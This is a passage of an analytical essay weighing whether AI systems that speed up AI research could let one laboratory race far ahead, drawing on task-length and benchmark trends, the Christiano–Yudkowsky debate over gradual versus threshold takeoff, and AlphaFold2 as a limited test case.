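Some of the 2026 evidence suggests that the feedback could become strong. Globaia reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles every four months, or grows eightfold each year. Research projects are long tasks, so AI systems should be able to complete a growing share of them if the trend continues. A single new method, reasoning, has also made a large difference. Models that use it have raised the top score on Epoch's index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't. A laboratory that could automatically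 find even a few methods like that, and keep them private, might get far ahead.

Epoch's other figures show little sign that any laboratory has done so. The frontier has risen in a straight line since September 2024, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it curve upwards. No model since GPT-4 has led for more than a few months, although such a loop should also make leads longer.

The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shape of a trend depends on the units. Index scores have risen at a steady rate while the length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, and nobody knows which measure better reflects the ability to do AI research. The frequent changes of lead are better evidence because they do not depend on the scale. But they cover only released models, and a company might keep its best system unreleased and use it to widen its lead.

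Feedback does not have to favour one company, either. Rivals a few months behind have their own capable models to help with research, and anyone can pay to use a model that the leader sells. To benefit more than its rivals, the leader has to either keep its best model to itself and give up the revenue, or have much more computing power to run it on. Human researchers and slow experiments also limit how much a faster AI assistant can help. Christiano expected people and AI working together to outpace AI alone for some time, which would make the acceleration gradual and give rivals time to react.

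Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop can have a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, the reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is just below 1 and grows if it is just above 1. If AI research works like this, years of close competition below the threshold would be weak evidence about what happens above it. Christiano fairly objected that this view predicted almost nothing anyone could check beforehand, but that doesn't rule out a threshold.

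The AlphaFold2 case could not have tested any of this, because the model turns protein sequences into coordinates and cannot write code, design a network or plan an experiment. Owning it did not help DeepMind's engineers build the next system any faster. Self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own predictions, was the closest it came to a feedback loop. DeepMind did this once, to gain some accuracy on a task with little room left for improvement. Outsiders later trained on AlphaFold2's predictions too, which helped them catch up.
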